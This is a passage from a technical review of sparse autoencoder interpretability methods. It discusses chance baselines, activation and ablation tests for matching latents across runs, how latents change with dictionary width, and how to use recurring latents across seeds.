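With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this is 3.99 / 27.7, or about 0.14. One way to correct a score is to rescale it so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This turns Song and colleagues' 0.80 into about 0.77, so chance explains little of it.

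Random directions match more closely in small networks. In 64 dimensions, the best match among 512 random directions has a cosine of about 0.37, which is higher than the average of 0.35 that *PhysSAE* reports for networks trained on physics equations. Whether such an average shows any agreement therefore depends on the number of dimensions in the activations and the number of latents in the dictionary.

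High chance scores are also a problem for Song and colleagues' synthetic test. They generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and measured how well each SAE recovered them. TopK SAEs scored 0.97, while standard ReLU SAEs peaked at 0.72 during training and ended at 0.63. Agreement between runs, measured by PW-MCC, followed the same curve as recovery and ended at similar values. This is their main evidence that PW-MCC can serve as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown. But by a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the ReLU result may be little better than chance, though the TopK result is far above it.

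Uniformly random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because real decoder directions tend to concentrate in part of the space, where chance matches are closer. If the real directions occupied only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions within those dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.38 with a given latent's direction. Drawing the random directions with the same covariance as the real ones gives a fairer comparison. The share of latents matched at a cosine of 0.7 or higher needs much less correction, because chance matches almost never reach that threshold.

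The baseline has to repeat every choice behind the score, including the pairing method, the absolute value and any search for the best layer. Even then, correcting for chance can change which model looks better. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an example from comparisons of vision and language models, where the score was the maximum over all pairs of layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, the raw score rose with model size, with a trend of 0.68, but the trend became −0.85 after correction because the chance level of the maximum differed between models. It is therefore safest to report the raw score and the baseline with the corrected score.

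*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at ICML 2026 under this title and as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, compares each measure with its own random-dictionary baseline during SAE training. With limited compute and stored activations, reconstruction could seem to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. These results fit the short runs on Gemma, which reconstructed well although few of their latents matched the reference.

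The same study treats the scores of different seed pairs as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run can shift four scores. Error bars computed as if the ten scores were independent will usually be too narrow.

### Whether matched latents fire together

Two latents can write the same direction into the reconstruction and still respond to different text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure this with activation similarity. If z_a and z_b are the activations of the two latents on the same tokens, then:

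activation similarity = mean(z_a × z_b) / √(mean(z_a²) × mean(z_b²))

Activation similarity is 1 if the latents' activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity places no limit on it, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Suppose one latent fires on legal citations in American texts, another fires on those in British texts, and both have the same decoder direction. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, if two features always occur together with equal strength, a latent for one and a latent for the other can have perpendicular decoder directions and an activation similarity of 1.

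Real dictionaries show a milder form of this gap. In Nelson and colleagues' runs, paired directions were close on average, but fewer than half of the active latents agreed.

Reusing the 0.7 threshold for activation similarity without thought would be a mistake, because it can accept a partner that misses half of a latent's activity. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a latent whose activity is split among several latents with the same direction in another run. Its activation similarity with each of them is the square root of that latent's share of the squared activation. If two latents split the activity equally, each similarity is √0.5, or about 0.71, which passes the threshold.

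One-to-one matching cannot represent such a split, but the method that Suvorikova and colleagues propose can. It gives each latent a weight proportional to its mean squared activation. It then solves an optimal transport problem with a smoothing term to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between similar latents. If 60% of a latent's weight goes to one partner and 40% to another, that suggests a split. In the "lion" example of absorption, the share of weight that moves from the "starts with L" latent to the "lion" latent would show how much activity the "lion" latent took over.

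Suvorikova and colleagues derive these readings for small groups of latents considered in isolation. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same weight, so a latent may appear divided only because of this competition. The shares also depend on the similarity measure, the text and the amount of smoothing.

### Whether one latent can replace the other

For claims about what a latent does, the most direct test is to ablate it, which means setting it to zero, then separately ablate its match in the other run and compare the effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does this with two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The error of a match, summed over the test images, is:

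output error = Σ‖effect of the match − effect of the original‖² / Σ‖effect of the original‖²

Each setting had five SAEs, and one-to-one matching on decoder directions gave 2,560 pairs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the effects is at most half the size of the original effect.

| Setting | All pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that passed |
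|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half the width | 70% | 89% of 2,016 |

Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosine similarities above 0.7, so requiring both excluded no passing pairs in these settings. But 11% to 41% of the pairs that met this requirement still failed. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when the partners were shuffled.

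Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE added only 41 to 62 passing pairs in each setting.

The full test is slow because every ablation has to run through the later layers. A cheaper version compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE sits:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity and r is the overall activation strength of the match divided by that of the original. With the same cutoff of 0.25, this rule predicted the wrong outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines alone. The layer rule was devised after the main results were known, but it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents.

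The formula also shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is weak evidence that two latents do the same job. For any r, the layer error is at least 1 − (cρ)². With a cosine of 0.7, the error is therefore at least 0.51, even if the latents fire in perfect proportion. An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87.

A pair of latents can agree at the layer but disagree at the output. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on images that weren't used to find it. Researchers can use the layer error to screen many pairs, then measure the output error for the few latents their claim depends on.

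These percentages may not apply to language models. The SAEs used ReLU, and those on DINOv2 layer 6 had about 552 active latents per token, far more than the language-model SAEs discussed earlier. A comparison of matching methods on this kind of test may be published later. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous benchmark, then under review, that uses ablation and substitution to evaluate cosine and optimal-transport matching.

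### Choosing and testing a threshold

A decoder cosine of 0.7 is a reasonable default threshold for calculating a reappearance rate, mainly because it allows comparison with published rates. A claim that two latents are interchangeable needs a stricter rule. In the vision experiments, the thresholds were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Both were fitted to ablation results in a separate setting and then kept fixed. Other researchers should reuse this procedure rather than the thresholds themselves, which may suit only those models and SAEs.

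It helps to plot the similarities of all the pairs before relying on a threshold. If they form two clusters, as in Paulo and Belrose's runs, moving the threshold slightly within the gap barely changes the result. If many pairs lie close to the threshold, the matched share depends partly on where the researcher placed it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several SAE designs and found that this changed the shares of recurring and one-run latents but not the ranking of the designs. Comparisons between designs may therefore be more reliable than any single percentage.

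Researchers can test their matching code on two altered copies of an SAE. For the first copy, they shuffle the latents and rescale each one without changing what it contributes, so the code should recover every latent. For the second, they keep the decoder directions in place but shuffle the encoders among them. Each matched pair then has a decoder cosine of 1, but its two latents respond to different inputs, so a check on activations or ablations should reject it. In the vision experiments, all 640 pairs from the first copy passed the ablation test and all 640 from the second failed.

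Researchers who make a claim about a single latent should report its best cosine similarity in every run, as well as the number of runs with a match. At a threshold of 0.7, best similarities of 0.69, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.74 give 3 matches out of 4, and so do 0.20, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the first count to 0 and leaves the second at 3.

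## Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Two dictionaries of the same width can disagree because of the seed. When one of them is wider, a latent can also lose its match because the additional latents have taken over its work. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent that fires on words starting with L. A wider dictionary can differ from it in several ways:

- **Splitting.** Narrower latents replace the L latent, for example one each for words starting with "la", "le" and "li".
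- **Absorption.** As in the earlier example, a "lion" latent takes over that word, and the L latent stops firing on it.
- **New latents.** The wider dictionary has latents for things that nothing in the small one covered.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from earlier work of how larger SAEs differ from smaller ones. In one, a latent for base64 text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In another, the larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that the smaller one did not represent.

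During training, both a TopK limit and an L1 penalty favour absorption. Let u be the direction for "starts with L" and v the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and perpendicular, so that the activation for the word "lion" is u + v. With a separate latent for each direction, the SAE needs two active latents and 2 units of activation. A single latent along u + v gives the same reconstruction with one active latent and √2 (about 1.41) units. Since "lion" always starts with L, this latent can always supply u, and the L latent doesn't need to fire.

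The information about the first letter is still in the reconstruction, inside the "lion" latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Moving latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one

Leask and colleagues asked whether any width gives a canonical dictionary, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each with the same sparsity penalty and between 768 and 98,304 latents.

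"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE was missing, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the paper calls it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and adding the latent counts it twice.

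Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper sorts them by direction. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Between the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel. One of them fires on "make sure", and even the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

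Adding a reconstruction latent only helps if its counterparts are removed. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents across the two SAEs whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole. They went from 768 to 12,288 latents in four doublings, adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Additions increased the number of active latents, swaps reduced it on average, and both lowered the error on average. Much of what a wider dictionary does, then, is rearrange the same information so that fewer latents have to be active.

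Error kept falling as width increased, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, the largest width, so none of these dictionaries looks complete.

The split between novel and reconstruction latents is approximate and depends on a threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs after exploring the data. A second SAE with 768 latents, trained from a different seed, would also contain some latents with no close match in the first, and adding them might also lower the error. Anyone using this method to study width should therefore first stitch in latents from another seed at the smaller width, and attribute only the excess over that baseline to width.

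### Breaking a latent into parts

The other test checks whether latents in a wide dictionary can be divided into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For a latent that fires on Albert Einstein, the parts included science and scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E.

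To check whether these parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave a language model explanations of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts came from. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When they replaced each part with the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

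So wide dictionaries contain combinations of features that narrower dictionaries list separately. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The result also concerns only the dictionary's geometry, and doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts when it processes text.

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty and give a toy example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one per combination, with only one active. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no latent for "blue".

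### The case that common features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come to a more hopeful conclusion about large dictionaries. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions, chosen from a fixed set of M. Their main theorem, the recovery principle, is about SAEs with m latents, where m is smaller than M. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all features outside the m most common. The SAE then recovers feature i if:

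pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer features pass the test and the common ones still pass. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The SAE may use K active latents, the same number that the data require.
- Its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible at that width.
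- For any two features, each is sometimes active without the other.
- The strengths of the active features vary freely, in all combinations.

The features "lion" and "starts with L" violate the third condition because the first implies the second. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such families. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but their directions may still mix the general feature with the specific one.

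The coloured-shapes example differs from the theory on the last condition. If "blue" and "square" are either on or off, the nine combined latents reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so training does not favour separate latents for colour and shape. If their strengths vary independently, a single fixed direction for blue squares cannot reproduce a strong blue with a weak square, so separate latents become worthwhile. Which case is closer to a real network is an empirical question.

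The theorem also guarantees recovery of relatively few features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows as the square root of the width, so a dictionary 16 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only four times as many. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

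### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, raising k from 32 at the smallest widths to 128 at the largest.

Of the latents at width 4,096, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE, using one-to-one matching on decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7. Matching on activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

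The 70% figure is for one width. The table shows results for Gemini at three widths, including controls with a second seed and with k raised to 128.

| Width | Original k | Match in a second seed, same width | Match in every larger SAE | Match in an SAE with k = 128, same width | Match in every larger SAE, starting from k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 43.2% |
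| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 50.3% | 39.3% |

The second-seed column shows how many latents match when only the seed changes, which is needed to interpret the other columns. At width 32,768, only 54.5% match across seeds, so the change in width can account for little of the loss behind the 48.5% persistence rate. At width 512, only 8% of latents have no match across seeds, but 41% have no match in at least one larger SAE. Most of that loss probably comes from the change in width and sparsity, though a latent at width 512 also has to match in eight larger SAEs, compared with two for a latent at 32,768.

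The fall in seed agreement from 91.8% to 54.5% may not be due to width alone. The SAE with 32,768 latents had twice the k of the two smaller ones, and a larger k lowered agreement in the Pythia experiments. Its latents also had less training on average. All three SAEs trained for the same number of steps, but the largest had eight times as many latents as the one with 4,096 and only twice the k, so its average latent fired a quarter as often.

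In a further test, SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different mixtures of the datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. On the same comparisons, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, typically gave about 1% agreement and at most 15%. Similarity between the datasets alone therefore doesn't explain the SAE result.

### A general latent that disappears and returns

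If large dictionaries recover both general and specific features, a latent lost to splitting should reappear once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on single words labelled by their first letter and first two letters. The table shows how often the Gemini SAE's latent for "starts with a" fired on the words in each group.

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
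| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words that the general latent misses. At 131,072, the general latent covers all four groups again, and narrower latents exist beside it. A study that compared width 512 with only one of these widths would have reported either that the latent breaks up (at 2,048) or that it is stable (at 131,072).

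Decoder matching would have missed this problem. Peng and colleagues express the general latent at width 2,048 as a mixture of directions from the largest SAE, with a weight of 0.92 on the "starts with a" direction. Since these directions are nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the two general latents should be close to 0.92. That is far above 0.7, even though the narrower dictionary's latent misses most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as".

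Raising k to 128 at the smaller widths removed the dip. This suggests that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, because a general latent and a specific one can fire together only if the limit leaves room for both.

### What carries over to language-model activations

An embedding summarises a whole text, unlike the per-token activations in the language-model experiments, and its model was trained to give related texts similar embeddings. The 70% persistence rate and the return of general latents may therefore not hold in the residual stream of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test.

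Results from language models support some of the pattern. On Pythia, wider dictionaries agreed less between seeds, and frequently active latents were more likely to recur. The novel latents in GPT-2 also fit the recovery principle, which implies that small dictionaries are incomplete. The disagreement with Leask and colleagues is about whether wide dictionaries must consist of combinations.

Sparsity could account for that disagreement. In the GPT-2 series, the average number of active latents rose only from 39.5 at width 1,536 to 43.9 at width 98,304. On Peng and colleagues' account, a dictionary that grows under such a tight limit on active latents should learn combinations, and the Einstein latent may be one of them. One test would be to retrain the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents at several higher values of L0 and repeat the meta-SAE analysis. If the latents still decomposed into the same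 parts, that would be evidence against the atomic theory for language models.

Even if the theory is right, its guarantee covers only features that are common in the training data. A feature for a rare concept, such as Supreme Court citations, may be missing at every width that is practical to train.

### Running a width comparison

The following plan suits a claim about one latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents.

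1. **Train at three or more widths.** Widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 are far enough apart to show a change, and the middle one shows whether a latent disappears and returns.
2. **Train two seeds at each width.** The agreement between them is the baseline for every comparison across widths. On Gemma-2-2B with 500 million shared activations, all six runs would take about 9 GPU-hours under the cost assumptions used earlier.
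3. **Hold sparsity fixed, then vary it separately.** Keeping k the same isolates the effect of width. Repeating the widest run with a larger k shows whether splitting was caused by a tight limit. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, keeping the penalty fixed does not fix L0, as the GPT-2 series shows, so report the measured value for each run.
4. **Compare firing as well as direction.** Collect inputs on which the original latent fires, and find which latents in the other SAE fire on them.
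5. **Record the outcome for each run.** Use the table below, and set the cutoff for "nearly all inputs" from the second seed at the original width.

| Outcome | What the other dictionary contains | What can still be claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | One latent with a similar direction that fires on nearly all the same inputs | The latent appears at both widths |
| Partly absorbed | A latent with a similar direction that misses a recognisable subset, where a narrower latent fires | The two latents together cover the concept |
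| Splits | Several narrower latents that together cover nearly all the inputs | A group of latents covers the concept |
| Vanishes | No latent or group of related latents that covers the inputs | The latent appears at the original width only |

The reverse of splitting can happen in a narrower dictionary, where the "lion" latent may have no match because a broader latent for animals fires on the same inputs and many others. The claim about lions then depends on the wider dictionary.

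When a latent splits into several in a wider dictionary, the claim should describe the group. For example, "The model has a feature for words starting with L" becomes "at width 65,536, a group of 12 latents fires on 94% of words starting with L and on 3% of other words". The number of latents in the group will probably change at the next width, so a replication needs to reproduce the group's coverage.

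Groups also need a stricter test than single latents, because adding members always increases coverage. If 20 latents each fire independently on 0.5% of unrelated words, at least one fires on about 9.5%. Researchers should therefore choose the group on one half of the inputs and measure both percentages on the other half. Peng and colleagues did the same when selecting single latents for their categories.

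### Repeating the whole analysis

A finding about the whole dictionary has no single latent to follow, so checking it at another width means repeating the full analysis. Karne does this with the Gemma-3-27B SAEs used in the label study described earlier. For pairs of sentences, Karne measures the share of latents active on either sentence that are active on both. With 16,384 latents, this overlap averaged 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, 0.50 for Serbian and Russian, and 0.39 for English and a Russian paraphrase.

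Karne then repeated the measurement with 262,144 latents and, separately, with a higher L0 at the original width. The four comparisons kept the same order and the same pattern across layers, but every overlap was lower in the wider dictionary. The conclusion that changing the script matters least therefore holds at both widths, although the value 0.73 depends on the width.

Changing one setting at a time and reporting which numbers moved is good practice for any SAE study, but these checks cover only the overlap result. For the finding that automatic labels fail on Serbian, Karne reports repeats with smaller Gemma models and a second labelling model. Those repeats don't show whether latents from a wider dictionary would miss Serbian as often. Such latents may be narrower, and could plausibly miss it more often. The repeat at another width should include the labelling result, because readers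 are most likely to act on it.

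## Preferring latents that recur across runs

A researcher with several runs and a rule for matching latents can keep only the latents that recur, but whether this is wise depends on what the other latents are. Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens.

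### How recurring latents differ from one-run latents

On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the 95 other runs. The share of latents that recurred was 52.2%, and 9.8% appeared in almost no other run. Given the overall mean, the remaining 38% must average matches in about 60% of the other runs. A filter set at 95% therefore also removes many latents that reappear more often than not. The 52.2% and 9.8% figures are a little uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same model, layer and width, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

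To compare how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction:

1. Set N randomly chosen recurring latents to zero.
2. Separately, set 4N randomly chosen one-run latents to zero.
3. Measure how much explained variance each reconstruction loses.
4. Put each reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the original activation, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

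They removed four times as many one-run latents as recurring ones because one-run latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. The one-run group therefore fires about 1.6 times as often in total, which should make its removal more noticeable. Even so, removing it barely changed explained variance and raised next-token loss only modestly, while removing the recurring latents did much more damage on both measures. The paper plots these effects but doesn't give their sizes in the text.

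Both measures are averages over all tokens, so any single rare latent has little effect on them. If removing a latent raises the loss by 1 nat on every token where it fires, and it fires on 0.18% of tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0018 nats. The test shows that one-run latents contribute little to typical predictions, but a latent for Supreme Court citations could still matter a great deal for predicting citations.

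The groups also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the latents, kept the explanations with a detection score above 0.7, and counted certain words in them.

| Word in the explanation | Reappearance rate below 5% | 5% to 10% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
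| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

A typical one-run latent responds to words starting with "Tor", while a typical recurring latent responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The contrast is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Much of the change happens just above the 5% cutoff, so latents that reappear in even a few runs already look different from those that almost never do.

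Recurring latents were 4.5 times as likely as one-run latents to have a perfect detection score. But 1,020 of the roughly 1,600 one-run latents also had explanations that scored above 0.7. As the paper describes the test, only 2 of the 14 passages were random, and the others were apparently chosen because the latent was active on them. Answering yes for every passage would therefore score about 0.86, so 0.7 is a low threshold.

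### One-run latents share a region that recurs

A one-run latent may be one of several ways to divide a region that every run represents. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by measuring how many dimensions each group of decoder directions occupies:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Directions spread evenly over 100 dimensions have an effective rank of 100. With equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was about 500 for one-run latents and 620 for recurring ones, out of a possible 768.

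They then took the main directions of the one-run latents from one run and measured how much of another run's one-run latents these directions captured. The directions captured nearly as much as the other run's own main directions did, so the two sets occupied much the same region even though the individual latents differed.

This region is large, however, and even a random subspace of 500 out of 768 dimensions would capture about 65% of a direction's squared length on average. High overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a specific shared structure. In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one run to recognize one-run latents from their decoder directions, then applied it to another run. It did almost as well there as on the first run, with F1 scores of about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cutoff for a one-run latent. F1 combines the share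 of one-run latents found with the share of flagged latents that are in fact one-run, and a perfect score is 1.

Published dictionaries show a related pattern within a single run. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups similar decoder directions and counts the dimensions needed to capture at least 80% of each group's variance. The median group had 2.18 latents per dimension in a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 in a Mistral-7B SAE. If the variance were spread evenly, the ratio would be about 1.25. So several latents often share a lower-dimensional space, although this analysis doesn't test whether the space recurs with a new seed.

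When a latent has no match in another run, that run may still contain the same information. But locating the information in a region of 500 dimensions does not support a claim about one concept, because a region that size holds far too many. Such a claim requires finding a small group of latents in the other run that together serve the same function as the unmatched latent.

### Labelling, pooling and combining runs

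The simplest way to use reappearance rates is to keep the original dictionary and label each latent with its rate. This requires only the repeat runs and leaves the latents already studied unchanged. Deleting the low-rate latents is more drastic, since a 95% cutoff would remove 48% of the GPT-2 dictionary. Enforcing that cutoff with confidence would also take the 59 repeats calculated earlier. The vision experiments in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* showed that a high rate based on decoder directions doesn't guarantee a repeatable effect.

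Gerasimov and colleagues also used the rates to build a new dictionary:

1. Go through the latents of several runs in order, adding each to a pool if its cosine similarity with everything already there is below 0.7.
2. Calculate each pooled latent's reappearance rate among these runs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest rates.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

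The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the lowest-rate latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. On SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, the pooled dictionary's average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and its accuracy at detecting a concept with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Two ablation-based scores fell, one from 0.269 to 0.258 and the other from 0.107 to 0.090.

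A modest number of source runs was enough to fill most of the new dictionary with high-rate latents. Ten GPT-2 runs would take about 7 GPU-hours under the earlier assumptions, and the final training adds almost no time. The method suits projects that have not yet chosen their latents, because switching to a new dictionary after that means rechecking every earlier finding.

Some latents in the pooled dictionary will still be unreliable. An ordinary run has only about 8,550 recurring latents, so filling 16,384 places means including latents with lower recurrence rates. In Gerasimov and colleagues' example, the lowest rate was around 0.3, and the final training reduced some latents' rates further. Researchers should therefore measure the rates again on the finished dictionary, using runs that did not contribute to the pool. The pooling rule can also merge latents that point in similar directions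 but fire on different text.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine whole runs without selecting latents. Their first method, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different starting weights. They prove that this average equals the reconstruction from one large dictionary containing every run's latents, with each latent's activation divided by the number of runs. Their second method, boosting, trains the SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by those before it. They compare both methods with a single SAE that has as many latents as eight ordinary ones. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

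| Method | Explained variance | Stability score | Ablation test score | Training time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 | 0.096 | 11 hours |
| One wide SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 | 0.138 | 60 hours |
| Bagging, 8 SAEs | 0.974 | 0.633 | 0.016 | 89 hours |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 0.995 | 0.583 | 0.117 | 125 hours |

Bagging raises stability from 0.581 to 0.633 without making latents more reliable. Gadgil and colleagues repeat each method five times and score a latent by its closest match anywhere in the other four repeats. That search covers four dictionaries for an ordinary SAE and 32 for a bagged ensemble. Bagging leaves every latent's direction unchanged, so the larger search explains the gain.

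Bagging also makes ablation harder. With eight runs, each supplies an eighth of the reconstruction, so removing one run's latent for a concept leaves the other seven versions in place. This probably explains the low ablation score. Gadgil and colleagues also attribute poor results on such tasks to redundant latents.

Combining runs is more useful for finding relevant latents. On Gemma, the best single latent for telling positive from negative product reviews was 80% accurate in an ordinary SAE and 88% accurate in a bagged ensemble, though the error margins overlap slightly. Boosting gives the best reconstruction, but its later SAEs depend on the errors of the earlier ones, so eight boosted SAEs do not count as eight independent runs.

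### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Retraining a large SAE can take too much compute, and published SAEs often come without repeat runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict from one run which latents would reappear in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded latents with a match in only one other run and those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

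They then trained a logistic regression on six statistics. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Statistic | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding: average cosine similarity with the ten closest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution: rise in error when the latent is set to zero, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 |
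| Mean activation when the latent fires | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

Latents with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. This surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected isolated directions to recur because every run would have to learn them, while a crowded region would allow many alternatives.

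One possible explanation is that a crowded latent is more likely to have a match by chance. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. The activations of matched stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. When they randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys the correspondence between runs, crowding no longer predicted anything.

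This finding may only appear to conflict with the idea that one-run latents share a region, because crowding depends on a latent's ten closest neighbours, while effective rank depends on how a whole group spreads out. One-run latents could occupy fewer dimensions overall and still lie far from one another within them.

The predictor transfers well between Pythia models, but it transfers to GPT-2 only after an adjustment. All but the last two columns of the table below use the classifier trained on Pythia-70M.

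| Target model | Pythia-70M scaling | Rescaled on the target | Trained on the target's own labels | Firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 1B tokens | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M, 500M tokens | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small, 500M tokens | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

Without rescaling, the GPT-2 ranking was worse than guessing. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so it dominated the other statistics. Rescaling each statistic by its mean and spread in the new SAE solves most of the problem and requires no repeat runs on the new model.

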